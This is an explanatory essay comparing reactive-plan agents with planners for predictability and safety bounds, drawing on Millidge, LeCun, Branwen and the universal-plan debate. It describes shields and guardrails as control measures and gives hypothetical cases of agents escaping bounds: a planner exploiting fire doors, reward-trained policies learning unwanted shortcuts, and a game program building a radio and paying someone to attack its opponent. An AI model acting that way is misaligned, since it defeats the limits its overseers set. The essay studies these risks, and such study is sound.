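# Restricting AI agents to pre-learned reactive plans, and whether this makes them easier to predict and bound

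## What reactive plans, planners and behavioural bounds are

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that repeatedly takes in observations and acts on them. Broadly, it can either look up a response that a designer wrote or training produced before the agent went into use, or work out a course of action on the spot by searching through possible futures. A recurring proposal in AI safety is to allow only the first method, in the hope that people can then foresee what the agent will do and keep it within limits. The merit of this proposal depends a good deal on what "foresee" and "limits" mean, and the fields that study such agents don't all use the same terms.

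### Policies, plans and planners

A policy is a function from what the agent observes to the action it takes. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) write it as π: S → p(A) in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. For each state in the set S, the policy gives a probability for each action in the set A. A policy is deterministic if it gives all the probability to one action in each state, so that the same state always leads to the same action.

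A reactive plan is a policy written as a stored rule or program that fixes what to do in each situation it covers, and the agent follows it without searching ahead. A reactive plan that covers every possible situation in its domain is a universal plan. McDermott (1992), in *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior*, calls a plan reactive if it specifies how the agent is to react to sensory data at run time. He contrasts this with "open-loop" control, where the agent runs through a fixed list of steps regardless of its sensor readings, which works only if the controller has an excellent model of the world. McDermott's reactive plans can contain loops, local variables and interrupts. They can also keep a memory, unlike the "purely reactive" agent of Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1998), in *Computational Intelligence*, which has no internal state.

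A plan library is a finite set of plans from which the agent chooses instead of building new ones. The idea developed in work on robots. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes one such robot, which held its beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit data that it could reason about.

A planner uses a model of the world to compare possible courses of action at run time and chooses one according to an objective. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, in their textbook on acting, planning and learning, also describe planning as a search over alternatives using a predictive model. Moerland and colleagues use "model" to mean something an algorithm can query in any order. It can return to the same starting point and try another move, as people do in their heads, whereas a robot in a real corridor cannot. They also distinguish planning by how solutions are stored. A planner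 temporarily holds a local solution that covers only some states, while reinforcement learning (learning from reward) permanently stores a global solution meant for all states. In machine learning, the same contrast is called direct versus amortised optimisation.

Finally, online learning is any change to an agent's plans, policy or stored skills after it has gone into use.

Few working agents rely purely on lookup or purely on search. A common arrangement is the receding horizon, which Ghallab and colleagues describe as a loop in which the agent plans up to some cutoff, carries out one or more of the planned actions, observes, and decides whether to plan again. With a cutoff of one step, the agent hardly searches at all. The textbook section *1.5 Agent Design Space* calls such an agent greedy or myopic, and places it between agents that ignore the future and agents that plan without a fixed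 limit. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess and Go, has both a stored global solution and a model to search with.

McDermott's own system is harder to classify. Its controller always follows a reactive plan, while a planner running alongside it simulates how that plan might turn out, looks for improvements, and swaps in the better version. Search therefore shapes most of what the agent does over an hour, even though it is only looking up what to do in any given second. Whether an agent counts as "restricted to reactive plans" depends partly on the time period considered. Online learning raises the same difficulty.

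### A delivery robot with eight situations

For example, a delivery robot might work in an office building whose corridors are divided into squares. Its three yes/no sensors detect an obstacle in the square ahead, a junction, and a parcel in its tray. On each step it can roll one square ahead, left or right, or it can wait. The sensor readings combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, so the robot's whole policy fits in a table of eight rows.

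| Obstacle ahead? | At a junction? | Carrying a parcel? | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | ahead |
| no | no | yes | ahead |
| no | yes | no | left, towards the mail room |
| no | yes | yes | right, towards the offices |
| yes | no | no | wait |
| yes | no | yes | wait |
| yes | yes | no | wait |
| yes | yes | yes | wait |

A designer who picks one of four moves for each of eight rows has 4^8 = 65,536 tables to choose from. Once she has chosen, anyone with the table and the three readings knows the robot's next move. (Each further sensor doubles the number of rows, which matters a great deal in larger domains.)

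Suppose the same robot also has a map, a destination and a planner that looks ten steps ahead. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 sequences to compare, although a good search algorithm can discard most of them early. If the map shows a nine-step route to an office by the left-hand corridor and a ten-step route by the right, the planner picks the left. If someone then marks a door in the left-hand corridor as shut on the map, or moves the destination a few squares, the best sequence may begin with a move to the right, even though the three sensor readings are the same.

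The planner is still deterministic. A second computer with the same map, destination and search code, including the rule for breaking ties, can rerun the search and get the same move. But an observer has to know more and do more work to predict the planner than to predict the table. The table has a drawback too. Because it doesn't use the map, the robot with the table still goes left if the mail room moves to the other side of the building.

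The table also leaves more open than it seems to, because it fixes the response to each situation but not which situation comes next. That depends on the building and the people in it. The move at step t is a_t = π(o_t), where o_t stands for the sensor readings at that step. The next readings, o_{t+1}, depend on the state of the whole building, and the three sensors show very little of it. The eight rows include all four moves, so for each of the planner's 1,048,576 ten-step sequences, some series of readings would produce it. Most of those series cannot occur in a real corridor, but ruling them out requires knowledge of the corridor.

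The table constrains outcomes even less. If a person is standing in the way, they step aside after ten seconds and the parcel arrives, but if someone has left a cart in the same spot overnight, the robot waits until morning. The robot follows the same row of the table in both cases because its sensor cannot tell a person from a cart. The textbook section *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* describes another delivery robot, which fetches coffee and mail. It has four locations and four yes/no features, and so 4 × 2^4 = 64 states. If that robot could sense only three of the yes/no features, and not its location, each row of its table would have to cover eight states that it could not tell apart.

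Anyone can read the eight rows in the example, but a learned policy is usually a neural network. Ghallab and colleagues warn that a reactive function learned end to end is typically a "black box", difficult to explain or verify. The agent still does no searching, and its response to a given input is still fixed, but running the network may be the only practical way to find out what that response is.

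### The next action, the sequence and the outcome

Predicting what an agent will do can mean predicting its next action, its whole sequence of actions, or the outcome they lead to. The table in the example specifies the next action, but the sequence and the outcome depend on the building too. With a strong planner, the outcome can be easier to predict than the next action. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could not foresee its moves but knew that it would steer the board towards positions in which it won. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes confidence in the final result rising as confidence in the next move falls.

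This kind of forecast covers only the outcome the planner optimises, and only if the planner is good enough to achieve it. Someone who knows that Deep Blue will win still can't predict how many pawns it will have left. That doesn't matter in chess, but a delivery planner that reaches the right office may have pushed a cart into a fire exit on the way.

For many purposes, the outcome is still the right thing to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that anticipating every step of an AI system is often impractical and may even be undesirable, since people also use these systems for outputs they could not produce themselves. On this view, when a delivery robot fails, what matters is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure. For the robot with the eight-row table, the cleaners' schedule might be a better guide to failures than the table.

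Researchers also measure the consistency of an agent's action sequences separately from the consistency of its outcomes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 language models, running each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the sampling temperature to zero to remove the deliberate randomness from its choice of words. They scored an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. For sequences, they compared how often each type of action occurred across runs and, separately, the order of the actions. Outcome consistency was low for all the models. The mix of action types was much steadier than the order, a pattern they call "what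 but not when". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, also distinguishes sequences from outcomes, giving the example of an agent that gets through a maze on one attempt and fails the same maze on the next.

Consistency is a weaker property than predictability, though. An agent may repeat itself exactly every time and still surprise everyone on the first run.

### Predictability in the planning literature

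Researchers in automated planning use "predictable" more narrowly, to describe a robot's plan from the viewpoint of someone who watches part of it and tries to guess the rest. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, distinguish three terms that earlier work had confused. When the observer knows the robot's goal, a plan is explicable if it is close to what the observer expects, and predictable if it reduces the ambiguity over which plan the robot is carrying out. A plan is legible if it reduces the ambiguity over which goal the robot is pursuing.

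They illustrate the difference with a robot that moves on a grid and cannot go backwards. Several routes to the goal are equally short, and all are explicable because the observer would find any of them reasonable. Only one of these routes is also predictable, because its first step leaves only one way to finish. A route can also be predictable without being explicable. An opening move that nobody expected may leave only one way to continue, so the observer can easily predict the rest even though the robot's behaviour is hard to make sense of.

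*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) turns the idea into a score that is inversely proportional to the number of ways the observer thinks the plan could continue. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) uses probabilities instead. A plan is t-predictable to the degree that an observer who has seen its first t actions can infer the rest. The robot looks for a plan that maximises P(a_{t+1}, …, a_T | S, G, a_1, …, a_t), where S is the starting situation and G is the goal.

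On these definitions, predictability is a matter of degree and depends on both the agent and what the observer believes. A planner can also search for predictable behaviour. A robot that picks its route so that people can guess the rest does more planning than one that takes any short route, so the definitions do not make search and predictability opposites. Their weakness is that they assume the observer knows the robot's goal. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the observer may have the wrong goal in mind, and a forecast based on the wrong goal can hold for a while and then fail. A person who predicts the agent by reading the eight-row table does not need to know its goal.

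### Behavioural bounds

A behavioural bound is a set of behaviours that the agent has been shown never to leave. If R is the set of all runs the agent can produce in the environments under consideration, and B is the set of acceptable runs, the bound holds if R is contained in B. We can establish this without knowing which run will happen. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over.

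For the delivery robot, one bound is that it never rolls ahead when the obstacle sensor reads "yes". An engineer can check the table for this by reading four rows. The planner has no such table, but an engineer can hold it to the same bound by removing the forbidden moves from its search or by putting a filter between the planner and the wheels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) develops this kind of filter, called a shield, for agents that learn. The shield overrides any choice that would violate a formal specification. Building it requires the specification, the agent's inputs and outputs, and a simplified model of the environment, but no knowledge of the learner's inner workings. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the guarantee that, for an agent D, a shield S and a specification φ, the combined system D ∘ S never violates φ.

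If a shield can bound a planner about as well as inspection can bound a table, then restricting the agent to lookup has to offer something more, such as an easier proof or a tighter bound. A shield does require someone to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, but some bounds on a table also require knowledge of the agent's surroundings. Checking the table's four rows is enough to show that the robot never rolls ahead when the sensor reads yes. Showing that it never hits anyone also takes assumptions about the building, such as whether the sensor picks up glass doors and whether people run into the robot from behind. A bound like this can also be too loose to be useful, since a robot that waits behind a cart all night satisfies it.

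Rabanser and colleagues also write of "bounded" severity when agents fail, but they estimate it from a sample of runs judged by a language model. The sample is evidence of how severe failures have been so far, while a behavioural bound must also cover runs nobody has seen.

### When the table can change

So far the table has been fixed, but Ghallab and colleagues hold that it is always desirable for an agent to keep learning while it works, so that it can adapt as its environment changes. Suppose the delivery robot may rewrite its own rows. If it may rewrite any of them, it can reach 65,536 tables, and an inspector who approved the original has checked only one. Once the robot changes its table, her prediction of its next move and her bound may no longer hold. If it may rewrite only the four rows without an obstacle, it can reach 4^4 = 256 tables, and in all of them it waits when something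 is in the way. Her bound therefore still holds, though she can no longer predict the robot's next move at a junction.

In that second case, she approves a rule for changing tables without knowing which table will result. Arbital describes a similar situation, in which an agent builds its own successor and has to accept the design without knowing the successor's exact outputs.

Is an agent restricted to reactive plans easier to predict, or to bound, than a planner doing the same job? If so, how much of that advantage remains once the agent can learn new plans while in use?

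## The argument for preferring learned policies to planners, and the replies

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that agents that mostly rely on learned responses are probably much safer than agents that plan. He based this on the difference between direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out the best answer to each problem as it arises. An amortised optimiser uses many solved problems to learn a function that maps problems to answers, and then only evaluates that function. Training takes a lot of computation but each later answer takes little, so amortisation saves computation overall if the function is used often enough.

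### The two optimisation problems

Millidge writes both problems for statistical inference, where the task is to estimate a hidden quantity θ from an observation x. The direct version is

θ*_direct = argmin_θ KL[ q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ) ]

Here p(x, θ) is a model of how observations and hidden quantities occur together, and q is the solver's current estimate. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the estimate fits the model. The solver starts afresh with each x and adjusts q until the misfit is as small as it can make it. (Strictly speaking, it adjusts the parameters of q and not θ itself, a looseness that a reader of the post queried.)

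The amortised version is

φ* = argmin_φ E_{(x, θ*) ~ D} [ L(θ*, f_φ(x)) ], and then θ̂ = f_φ*(x)

D is a collection of past problems, each paired with a good answer θ*, and L measures how far f's answer is from θ*. The minimisation runs during training and sets φ, the weights of a neural network. After that, answering a new problem takes one evaluation of f.

For an agent, x becomes the situation s and the answer becomes an action a. A planner computes argmax_a U(s, a) at every decision, where U is the value that its model and objective assign to the action. A learned policy computes f_φ(s). U may have shaped the policy during training, but the policy does not use it to choose actions at run time. Millidge therefore describes agents with learned policies as repeating and generalising behaviour that earned reward in the past, whereas a planner pursues the reward itself.

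### What more computing power does to each

A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a fast computer, not past games, and it plays better as the computer gets faster. Its play can also change completely when it searches deeper. Suppose the delivery robot's planner looks ten steps ahead and always keeps to the corridors. On a faster computer it looks thirty steps ahead and finds a shorter route through a fire door and across a courtyard. Its objective hasn't changed, and nothing in its past deliveries suggested this route. Millidge concludes that a planner with enough compute can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour.

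Now suppose the robot uses a network trained on a year of corridor deliveries. With more compute, the developers can train a larger network that matches those deliveries more closely. If no delivery went through the fire door, a closer match gives less probability to going through it. In Millidge's terms, the best possible result is the exact Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that the data justify, and extra compute only brings the network closer to it. If that posterior gives unsafe actions very little weight, getting closer to it makes the network safer. The main remaining danger is misgeneralisation, where the network wrongly gives weight to a dangerous action.

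Millidge also expects learned agents to follow the power laws that researchers have measured for generative models, in which each further reduction in error requires a multiple of the previous compute. He therefore thinks sudden jumps in ability are unlikely. He infers that developers could, at least in theory, characterise an agent's behaviour outside its training data before releasing it, and that this behaviour would probably stay close to what the agent did before.

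The same property makes the agent less useful. If someone asks a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment, the model can at best produce what people today would guess such a book contains, because its training data includes no such book.

Millidge expects advanced systems to combine learned policies with search and to rely mainly on the policies. He does not propose banning search, and he allows that a network might learn to search internally. He says he is highly uncertain about what advanced systems will look like.

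### Where the argument is weak

The argument assumes that because networks cannot generalise accurately far from their training data, they stay close to what they learned. This step is doubtful because a network still produces an output when it receives an unfamiliar input, and an inaccurate output need not be cautious. One reply to the post said that a policy can look like a competent optimiser on its training distribution and diverge arbitrarily far from that behaviour elsewhere, which is close to Millidge's own objection to planners.

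The power laws don't solve this problem, because they describe average error on data that resembles the training data, and no one can list all the other situations an agent might meet. To bound the agent, a developer has to know what kind of mistakes it will make in those situations, even if it is reasonable to hope that a larger network will make fewer of them.

Small errors can also compound. Suppose a policy errs on one step in a thousand in familiar situations, and each error leads to an unfamiliar situation where it fails on every remaining step. If the errors stayed isolated, a 100-step task would contain 0.1 failed steps on average. With compounding, an error on the first step causes 100 failed steps, an error on the second causes 99, and so on, which gives an average of about 0.001 × 5,050, or five failed steps. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the expected number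 of failed steps. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell for this quadratic growth. A planner that replans from its current situation has a better chance of recovering, provided its model covers that situation.

Another reply is that the training data may itself contain unwanted solutions. Millidge's robot learned from a year of sensible deliveries, but developers often train agents by letting them try things and rewarding success. In that case more compute mostly produces more experience. A robot that runs ten million simulated deliveries will eventually push the fire door, collect the reward for a fast delivery and learn to do it again. The finished policy then stays close to past behaviour that includes pushing the fire door. To rule this out, developers would have to find and remove the unwanted solutions from the data, and one reader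 asked whether that would be any easier than removing them from a planner's search. It may be easier in one respect, since developers can examine a dataset before release, while a planner may come upon the courtyard in the middle of a working day. That helps only if the dataset is small enough to examine and developers can recognise an unwanted solution.

Finally, people can build a planner around a learned policy. One discussion of the post compared two ways of using a "reward model", a network trained to score a language model's answers. Developers can train the language model until it tends to produce high-scoring answers at the first attempt, which is amortised optimisation. Or they can leave the language model unchanged, generate many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. This is direct optimisation, and it takes very little extra code. Suppose the language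 model gives a particular harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer above all others. A user who takes a single answer gets the harmful one 0.1% of the time, but a program that generates a thousand answers and keeps the highest-scoring one gets it 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63% of the time.

The network is the same in both cases, so a restriction to learned responses has to cover the whole system, including any loop that feeds the network's outputs back to it or chooses among them. Millidge himself regards step-by-step reasoning in language models as a very basic kind of planning.

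### Predicting where a stronger planner ends up

Forecasts can draw on more than past behaviour. As with Deep Blue, an observer may foresee where a planner ends up without foreseeing its moves. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger's forecast that they will reach the airport depends on believing that the friend wants to get there, can plan well enough to do so and knows the city.

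*Vingean uncertainty* takes this further with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible next moves. The observer therefore makes the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue is probably a good move that the observer had overlooked. The observer knows something about how the game will end that is missing from the move probabilities, because no person can work through all the games those probabilities allow.

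This favours planners less than it seems to, because the outcome is predictable when an agent keeps correcting towards a target, and that doesn't require search. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but anyone can say roughly how warm the room will be. The thermostat corrects towards its target by following a fixed rule, and a designer can write a reactive plan that does the same.

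At a given level of skill, restricting an agent to lookup does not help a person guess its next move. The argument behind Vingean uncertainty is that anyone who could foresee Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. This holds for any strong player, however it picks its moves. If a network chose equally good moves in a single evaluation, an unaided person would find them just as hard to foresee. (Arbital limits the claim to prediction "without machine aid".) The restriction can help if it also makes the agent less skilled, but Yudkowsky notes that an agent less competent than people can still surprise them if it searches among options that people handle poorly. Very simple games are an exception to the Vingean argument, since a perfect noughts-and-crosses player will not surprise someone who also plays perfectly.

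A strong planner is hardest to bound when it finds a good strategy that nobody foresaw. Yudkowsky imagines showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the eleventh century, who would not recognise it as a way to cool a house because they lack the physics. If that person wrote a list of forbidden cooling methods, it might include river water and open windows, but it would miss the air conditioner. A list of forbidden strategies has gaps where the planner knows more than the people who wrote the list. Limiting what the agent can touch or send does not require anyone to foresee its strategies.

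Bounding an agent's behavior requires knowing what the agent can affect. Yudkowsky's example is a noughts-and-crosses program that turns its own transistors into a radio and pays a bystander to attack its opponent. Lookup has an advantage here, because a finished table of moves has no entry for building a radio and the program does not search for other actions. A powerful planner that could model its own hardware might find a way to build one. This advantage is clearest when people can read the table. It is harder to tell which actions a large network trained on varied data has not learned.

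### A planner with its objective in view

The opposite view is that a planner is easier to control, because its designers can see and set its objective. Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher then at Meta, developed a design along these lines in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the design's six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts the results of an action, and a cost module scores the predicted states. An actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. The remaining two are a short-term memory and a configurator, which sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

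LeCun (2023) calls this "objective-driven AI" and divides the objective into a task term and guardrail terms that nothing may change. The guardrails apply to every state along the predicted path as well as to the end of it. In its simplest form, the agent chooses actions a_1, …, a_T to minimise

C_task(s_T) + Σ_t C_guard(s_t), with s_t = M(s_{t−1}, a_t)

where M is the world model and s_t is the predicted state at step t. LeCun identifies the procedure with model predictive control, a method that engineers have long used to run machinery.

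An engineer who wants to keep the delivery robot away from fire doors can add a guardrail term to its planner that heavily penalizes touching one. The term takes effect on the next plan, without retraining, and applies even to routes the robot has never considered. The engineer can also read the predicted path before the robot moves. With a learned policy, she would have to collect new examples, retrain the network and test whether it also avoided doors outside the examples. She can also shorten the planner's horizon, a setting that a network's weights don't have.

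LeCun (2024) therefore asks for systems that are "controllable & safe" by design, "not by fine-tuning". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* partly transcribes a talk in which he names large language models as the systems that depend on fine-tuning. He still held to the general approach in a 2026 conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. There he described using a predictive model and optimisation to find the actions that would produce a desired result, in fields from chemistry to robotics.

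This reverses Millidge's argument. A planner may well depart from its past behaviour, but the guardrails apply to the new behaviour too. How much they achieve depends on the cost function and the world model. If touching a fire door adds a penalty of 50 and the best route that avoids the door adds 60, the planner goes through the door. An engineer who wants a bound has to forbid the state outright, however much time it would save. The guardrail also scores only the states that the model predicts. If the model has never learned that a grey panel is a fire door, the route through it carries no penalty. A planner that compares thousands of routes is rather likely to find one that scores well only because the model is wrong about it.

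Much of the design is learned, too. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, divide the cost module in two. Designers hard-wire the "intrinsic cost", which covers basic needs such as avoiding pain, while a trainable "critic" predicts the future intrinsic cost. The agent plans over a limited horizon and relies on the critic for anything beyond it. The world model is also learned. The system therefore combines an objective that an inspector can read with two neural networks, both of which can fail on unfamiliar inputs, as a learned policy can.

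The hard-wired part is difficult to specify. LeCun's position paper requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that the agent does not drift towards bad behaviour, and suggests that it might include a drive to stand up, for a legged robot, and a dislike of human pain. A designer can compute whether a robot is standing from its joint angles, but no comparable formula exists for recognising human pain in a camera image. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves the hard problem of specifying this module. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* also notes that LeCun leaves the guardrail terms unspecified. These objections mean that a visible objective helps only as far as people can write down what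 they care about. They don't show that a learned policy would do better, since its trainers also have to convey what they want, through examples or rewards.

LeCun's own design (2022) combines planning and lookup. The agent plans when a task is new, then trains a policy to reproduce the results, a step LeCun compares to amortised inference. It can then act from the policy without searching. When it does, the guardrails no longer check each predicted path, and the agent avoids fire doors only as well as it learned to.

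### Pressure back towards search

Even if a restriction to lookup made agents safer, developers might not keep to it. Branwen's essay argues that they won't keep to a related restriction to "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the idea, meant a system that works out a recommendation and displays it, leaving people to act. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one.

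Branwen replies that people want results rather than advice, and that requiring human approval slows the system down. If approval takes up half the time of each trade at a trading firm, no improvement in the software can more than double the firm's speed. He adds that systems able to act learn better because they can choose what to learn from. To locate a cut-off on a scale to within one part in a thousand, a learner needs about a thousand randomly chosen examples, but only about ten if it picks each one to halve the remaining range. His evidence from industry includes YouTube, which switched from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. A lead researcher on that project called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years.

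Branwen's point about slow human approval counts against tool AI, but it gives no reason to prefer a planner to a reactive plan. Tool AI is barred from acting without human approval, whereas restricting an agent to reactive plans bars it from searching. Google Maps is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but it searches for routes. The delivery robot with its eight-row table acts without asking anyone and does no search. If anything, Branwen's point favours the table, because lookup is usually faster than search.

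Most of the advantages in learning do not require search during use either. Choosing informative examples, exploring in simulation and tuning a network's design can all happen before release, after which the developers can freeze the resulting policy. Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can decide to take no action. A similar proof would show that a planner can always match a table, since it can look up the table's answer and search no further. But this considers only performance. It ignores how much computation the system needs and how hard it is to show that the system is safe, and the second may matter more to a buyer who has to satisfy a safety regulator.

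Some of the competitive pressure also applies to reactive plans. Branwen points out that systems do better when they can spend extra computation on hard problems, which a fixed table cannot do. Where the extra computation helps a lot, a company that uses only lookup will lose customers to one that doesn't. This is a forecast about adoption, and it can be true even if the restriction works well for those who observe it. Branwen grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption, though he expects the pressure to persist. He also lists an opposing report, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win in the market despite the benefits of agency.

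He also remarks that data from routine use leaves out the catastrophic mistakes that competent people avoid, so a system trained only on such data may be harmless in ordinary conditions and "very unsafe" outside them. Letting the system explore and keep learning could help, but an agent that gathers its own data while in use changes its training distribution as it works. Millidge's forecast that it will stay close to its past behaviour then has to be made again each time the distribution changes.

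## Universal plans and the size of a complete reactive plan

A reactive plan can fully replace a planner only if it has a response for every situation the agent might meet. In the late 1980s, robot planning researchers argued over whether such a plan could be small enough to store. The argument began with *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987). Classical planners took a starting state and a goal and produced a sequence of actions from one to the other. Schoppers's program took only the goal. It had no information about where the robot would start or what would happen on the way, so it had to specify a reaction for each situation. He described the resulting universal plan as a compact representation of every classical plan.

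### The blocks and the baby

In Schoppers's benchmark problem, a robot arm has to build a tower of three blocks, A on B on C. A baby at the same table knocks down towers, snatches blocks out of the robot's hand and throws blocks at it. The robot may not touch the baby or take anything back, and it cannot keep the blocks out of the baby's reach. A fixed sequence of actions won't work because the baby can undo any step.

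A later patent by Schoppers, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, explains how to build and run a universal plan for this problem. Before the robot starts, a program works backwards from the goal. To put A on B, the arm has to lower A, which requires that it is holding A, that it is over B and that B is clear. Each condition has its own action with further conditions, and the program builds a tree of them until it reaches conditions that must already hold. The program also works out rules for the order of subgoals. For example, the gripper lifts one block at a time, so B has to go onto C before A goes onto B.

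At run time, the robot reads its sensors, follows the tree down from the goal to an unmet condition it can achieve immediately, takes the action that achieves it, and reads its sensors again. If the baby has knocked B off C in the meantime, the next pass leads back to picking up B. The robot never compares possible futures. As with the eight-row table, anyone who has the tree, the ordering rules and the sensor readings can work out the next action.

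### Counting plans and circuits

In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) objected that a complete plan would usually be too large to store. He defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from situations to primitive actions, which are actions the agent can execute immediately, so entries such as "think about it" are ruled out. He then asked how large an electronic circuit would need to be to compute this function.

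Suppose the agent has n yes/no sensors and a on/off outputs. Ginsberg assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. There are then 2^n situations, and for each one the plan picks one of 2^a combinations of outputs. The number of universal plans is therefore

(2^a)^(2^n)

The delivery robot has three sensors, and two outputs can encode its four moves. The formula gives (2^2)^8 = 65,536 tables, the same number as before.

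Now take a circuit of g logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. There are 16 types of gate, because a gate gives a yes or no for each of four input combinations. The gates have 2g inputs between them and the agent has a output lines, and each of these 2g + a connections can come from any of the g gates or n sensors. The number of circuits is at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

Each circuit computes one plan, so if there are fewer circuits of a given size than plans, some plans need a larger circuit.

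Suppose the robot has n = 10 sensors and a = 1 output, which might only tell it whether to act. There are then 1,024 situations and 2^1024 plans, a number with 309 digits. There are at most about 2^982 circuits of up to 60 gates, so they cover fewer than one plan in a trillion. The bound on the number of circuits first exceeds the number of plans at 63 gates. A circuit that size is tiny, but the same calculation gives about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 20 million for 30.

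Ginsberg puts the expected number of gates "on the order of" 2^n. His own equation gives a slightly smaller answer. With a = 1, taking logarithms to base 2 gives approximately

4g + (2g + 1) log₂(g + n) = 2^n

For large n, log₂(g + n) is close to n, so g is roughly 2^n/(2n), which is of order 2^n/n. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, expresses the same rate as w/log w for a plan over w states. The correction makes little difference to Ginsberg's conclusion, because each extra sensor still nearly doubles the circuit. Letting the robot act only approximately doesn't help either, because even the single yes/no output in the example requires a circuit that grows at this rate.

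The count applies to planners too, because a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, as Ginsberg acknowledges. He replies that people seem able to solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", so a machine might do the same, provided the world behaves predictably. His critics emphasized this condition.

### Structure in real domains

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, pointed out that Ginsberg had counted arbitrary functions. The same reasoning would make vision impossible, because most functions of an image's pixels also need exponentially large circuits. Real tasks have structure that a designer can exploit. Many combinations of sensor readings never occur, and many others call for the same response.

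The two sides tested this on a puzzle in which a robot stacks nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Ginsberg noted that the blocks can be arranged in more than 9! = 362,880 ways. Nils Nilsson had found a universal plan for the puzzle, but only by giving the robot sensors that indicated how much of the word was already stacked and which block to move first. Ginsberg was hardly surprised that a plan with such sensors worked.

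Chapman answered with Blockhead, a program he wrote in one day. He showed it copying a stack in a world of 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them. Its central circuit has only 152 gates. A separate visual system moves five markers around the scene and sends the circuit information about what lies under each one. For example, one marker tracks the block to copy, and another finds a block with the same letter. If other blocks are on top of the matching block, Blockhead moves them to the table without identifying them. A vast number of arrangements therefore give the circuit the same input.

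The 152-gate count excludes the visual system, which Chapman simplified by letting it read the program's record of where the blocks were. The markers also serve as memory, so the same scene can lead to different actions depending on where the markers are. An engineer could still inspect the circuit, but to predict Blockhead's actions she would need to know the marker positions and how the visual system moves them.

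Schoppers's own plans stay small by using variables. A rule such as "to clear a block, remove whatever is on top of it" covers every block. In a world of N blocks, which has about N^N states, Schoppers found that his plans grow only as N³. Nine blocks have about 387 million states. Ignoring constant factors, w/log w gives a plan size of about 14 million for that world, while N³ gives 729. But blocks suit this method unusually well, because the robot can treat nearly all of them alike. Ginsberg had already complained that Schoppers assumed without argument that robots would mostly face problems of this kind.

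Ginsberg also used the baby example to argue against Schoppers. Suppose the robot puts down one block and, while it fetches the second, the baby moves the first. The robot puts down the second block and goes back for the first, and the baby does the same thing again. A person would soon try something else, such as carrying both blocks together or locking the baby in the bathroom. The best choice might depend on whose baby it is, so the robot could need far more sensor readings than the positions of the blocks.

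That is a fair objection to the universal plan's competence, but the same behaviour is an advantage if the aim is to bound the robot, because a robot that keeps putting the same block back is easy to predict. People would want to rule out solutions such as locking up the baby, and Schoppers's version of the problem does so by forbidding the robot to touch the baby.

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described stored reactions as a cache that uses more memory so that the robot can respond sooner. He thought it undesirable to store everything or to work everything out on the spot, but defended using more memory. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished pure reactive plans, which cover all situations, from caching reactive plans, which cover only some and mostly store the results of earlier planning. He thought his critics, Chapman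 and Schoppers, both accepted the distinction.

A cache doesn't specify what the robot should do in a situation for which it has no entry. Ginsberg suspected that working this out was the computationally demanding part. Schoppers had shown in his dissertation that a decision tree could cut the time needed to find a stored plan by about 30 percent, but this doesn't help when no plan is stored.

### Small, fast and complete

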